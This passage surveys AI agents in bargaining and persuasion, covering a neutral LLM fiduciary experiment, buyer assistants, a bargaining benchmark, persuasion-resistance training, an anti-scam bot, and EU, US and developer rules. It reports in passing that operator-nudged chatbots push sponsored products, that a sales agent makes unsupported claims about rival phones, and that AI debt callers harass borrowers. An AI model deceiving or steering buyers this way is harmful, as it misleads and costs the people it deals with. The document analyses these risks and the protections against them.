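A rule imposed by the seller's developer still leaves the buyer dependent on the seller, so another option is to use a neutral third party. Legal scholars call someone an "information fiduciary" if they receive sensitive information and have a duty not to use or reveal it in ways that harm the person who shared it. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) gave this role to a language model that served both parties to a sale.

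The model enters only after the parties have agreed on a price. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while haggling, since the seller could charge more. Once the deal is binding, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. If the model then proposes faster delivery, both may gain.

In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over a web address that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. For half the pairs, the procedure continued after the deal:

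1. GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for about three minutes about what they wanted.
2. A second agent read both interviews and the original deal, and drafted a new agreement.
3. Each person privately accepted or rejected the draft. It replaced the original only if both accepted.

Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, versus 4.9 for those without it, and found the agreement fairer. Earlier software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, partly because they had to start negotiating again.

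The gains came from terms other than the price. The drafts kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Nearly all the drafts added terms about payment and timing, and most also specified who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original deals had any terms beyond a price, and those terms mostly restated the price or ownership.

The experiment does not show how much the extra terms were worth. Yang and Nyarko did not score the agreements against known preferences, and both people in a pair may accept a draft because it sounds professional. The comparison group had no interview, and participants with the model had been told to expect "win-win" improvements, which may have raised their satisfaction.

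The protection this duty gave also depended on the system's design. The agent that drafted the agreement saw both interviews, so a clause about fast delivery could hint at a secret deadline. Some legal scholars doubt that a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Others reply that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties. The concern about divided loyalty carries less weight in this experiment because the model did not make money from what people told it, but a commercial version might.

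A neutral assistant can improve a deal, but it does not correct an unfair price. If a seller has lied about a bicycle's brakes and charged 170, the assistant can suggest free delivery, though the seller can reject any draft that lowers the price.

### An assistant for one side

A buyer's own assistant can contest both the price and the small print. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six rental companies. Each contract included an extra charge of up to $12 that applied unless the customer cancelled it online before a deadline. The charge was cancelled in time in 36 per cent of rentals when customers had no assistant, 93 per cent when an assistant gave advice, and 97 per cent when the assistant could cancel for them.

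Assistants that could act saved their users $13.70 per day when the companies could not respond, and $8.70 when the companies could change their prices. Customers without an assistant paid about $0.40 more, which could easily be chance. The companies could defend themselves better by requiring customers to cancel by phone, which reduced the success rate with an assistant to 13 per cent.

The simulated customers read the contract terms on 83 per cent of days and mainly needed help acting on them. In field studies, 1 per cent or less of real shoppers open a licence agreement. Real customers would need help with both reading the terms and acting on them, and might ignore advice that the simulated ones followed.

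An assistant can also give away its user's bargaining position. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a user's behalf against a simulated opponent. If the agent reveals its user's limit, the opponent offers exactly that and refuses to change the offer. A bicycle buyer whose limit is 160 would therefore pay the full 160 if the assistant mentioned it.

Users can get some protection without extra software. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chatbots whose operators nudged them to recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price. A short request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. Such a request helps only people who already suspect that the chatbot may favour a sponsor.

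### Assistants that are hard to fool

A persuader may also try to influence the assistant. Making the assistant more resistant to persuasion is risky, because it also has to revise its answers when the other side is right. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to resist persuasion and to accept it when appropriate.

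Two models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn the researchers generated several possible replies, so each conversation branched into a tree. A reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. "I disagree" could score well if it led to the right answer later. The researchers then trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using a balanced mix of cases where the models should have kept their answer and cases where they should have changed it.

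The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For the last two columns, the researchers asked trivia questions and then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Correct before the challenge | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| To accept persuasion only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| To resist persuasion only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
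| Both | 23% | 73% | 73% |

The model trained only to resist was the hardest to misinform, but it started with more wrong answers and rarely changed its answers. Balanced training made the model slightly less resistant but preserved its accuracy. These are older models, and trivia suits the method because the model can often answer correctly without help. The trained model mostly decided by comparing how plausible the two answers seemed. This comparison is little help with a seller's claim about the brakes on one particular bicycle, because the claim is plausible whether or not it is true.

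The anti-scam program that Li and colleagues built in 2019 resists fraudsters and also tries to get identifying details from them. It learned from conversations between paired online workers. One played an attacker posing as customer service and earned a bonus for obtaining the other's address and card details. The other had to decide whether the partner was an attacker and, if so, keep the conversation going, with a bonus for learning the attacker's real name, address or phone number.

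The program protects people by using up time the scammer could have spent on a victim and by collecting details that might identify the scammer. The training data came from workers playing a game, so they don't show whether professional criminals would fall for the program. Delay also does less harm to an automated scammer, which can talk to other victims at the same time.

### European law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A label of this kind made no difference in the British experiment, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran in the week before the rule took effect.

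A stricter rule has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI practice that meets four conditions:

- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
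- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, all four conditions must hold, and the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The harm can be financial and need not be intended, which matters for programs that learn deceptive tactics in training. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

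The agent that sells a lesser phone could meet the second condition by claiming without support that rival phones perform worse over time. If that claim is false and persuades a buyer who would otherwise have refused, the agent may also meet the third. But getting a phone with 1 GB less memory than the buyer wanted is hardly significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't apply.

Undisclosed sponsored recommendations raise the same problem. Hiding the sponsor can be deceptive, but the harm is trivial if the product is a free book. A chatbot that steered people to mortgages they couldn't afford, in return for a hidden commission, would do far more harm and could meet all four conditions.

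Consumer law sets a lower bar because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading claims that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That could cover the claim about rival phones. Concealing the commercial purpose of a recommendation can also be unlawful, and the directive always bans hiding paid placement in search results. A chatbot's list of products looks much like a page of search results. However, the book experiment suggests that a label satisfying this rule may do little to protect shoppers.

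### American law

US law generally prohibits unfair or deceptive sales pitches, whether a person or a machine delivers them. Debt collection has more specific rules. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans harassment, false statements and threats of action that the collector doesn't intend to take. It also gives people the right to dispute a debt, which is important for someone like Ben, whose AI caller demanded money for a debt that had been settled.

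Some practices in the Chinese study would be hard to defend under these rules. The lender's staff also phoned borrowers' relatives and colleagues, but the Act mostly forbids collectors from discussing a debt with them. Under a federal regulation that took effect in 2021, more than seven calls in seven days about one debt are presumed to be harassment. The Chinese AI callers made nearly five calls on the second day alone, so they could have passed that limit on the third. But the Act mainly covers companies that collect debts for others, so it usually doesn't apply to a lender that uses an AI caller for its own loans.

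California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and so encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. It does not apply to operators who clearly disclose the bot, or to ordinary phone calls. A request for a donation is neither a purchase nor a sale, so even the chatbot that Shi and colleagues named simply "Jessie" would probably have been legal.

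### Developers' own rules

The companies that make the underlying models can also set limits, and two of the largest moved in opposite directions in 2025. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, listed persuasion among the dangers to measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and covered only risks that could cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and that met other tests, such as being measurable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

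Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. DeepMind justified the addition with its research on how generative AI manipulates people, and the study by Akbulut and colleagues later described a way to test for such manipulation.

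The difference is smaller for everyday selling than it looks. Both frameworks address very large-scale harm, which a phone shop or a debt collector is unlikely to cause. Both companies' usage rules forbid fraud and scams but allow businesses to build sales agents. An agent that pushes an inferior phone too hard is therefore still mainly a matter for consumer law, and the buyer has to notice that something is wrong before complaining.
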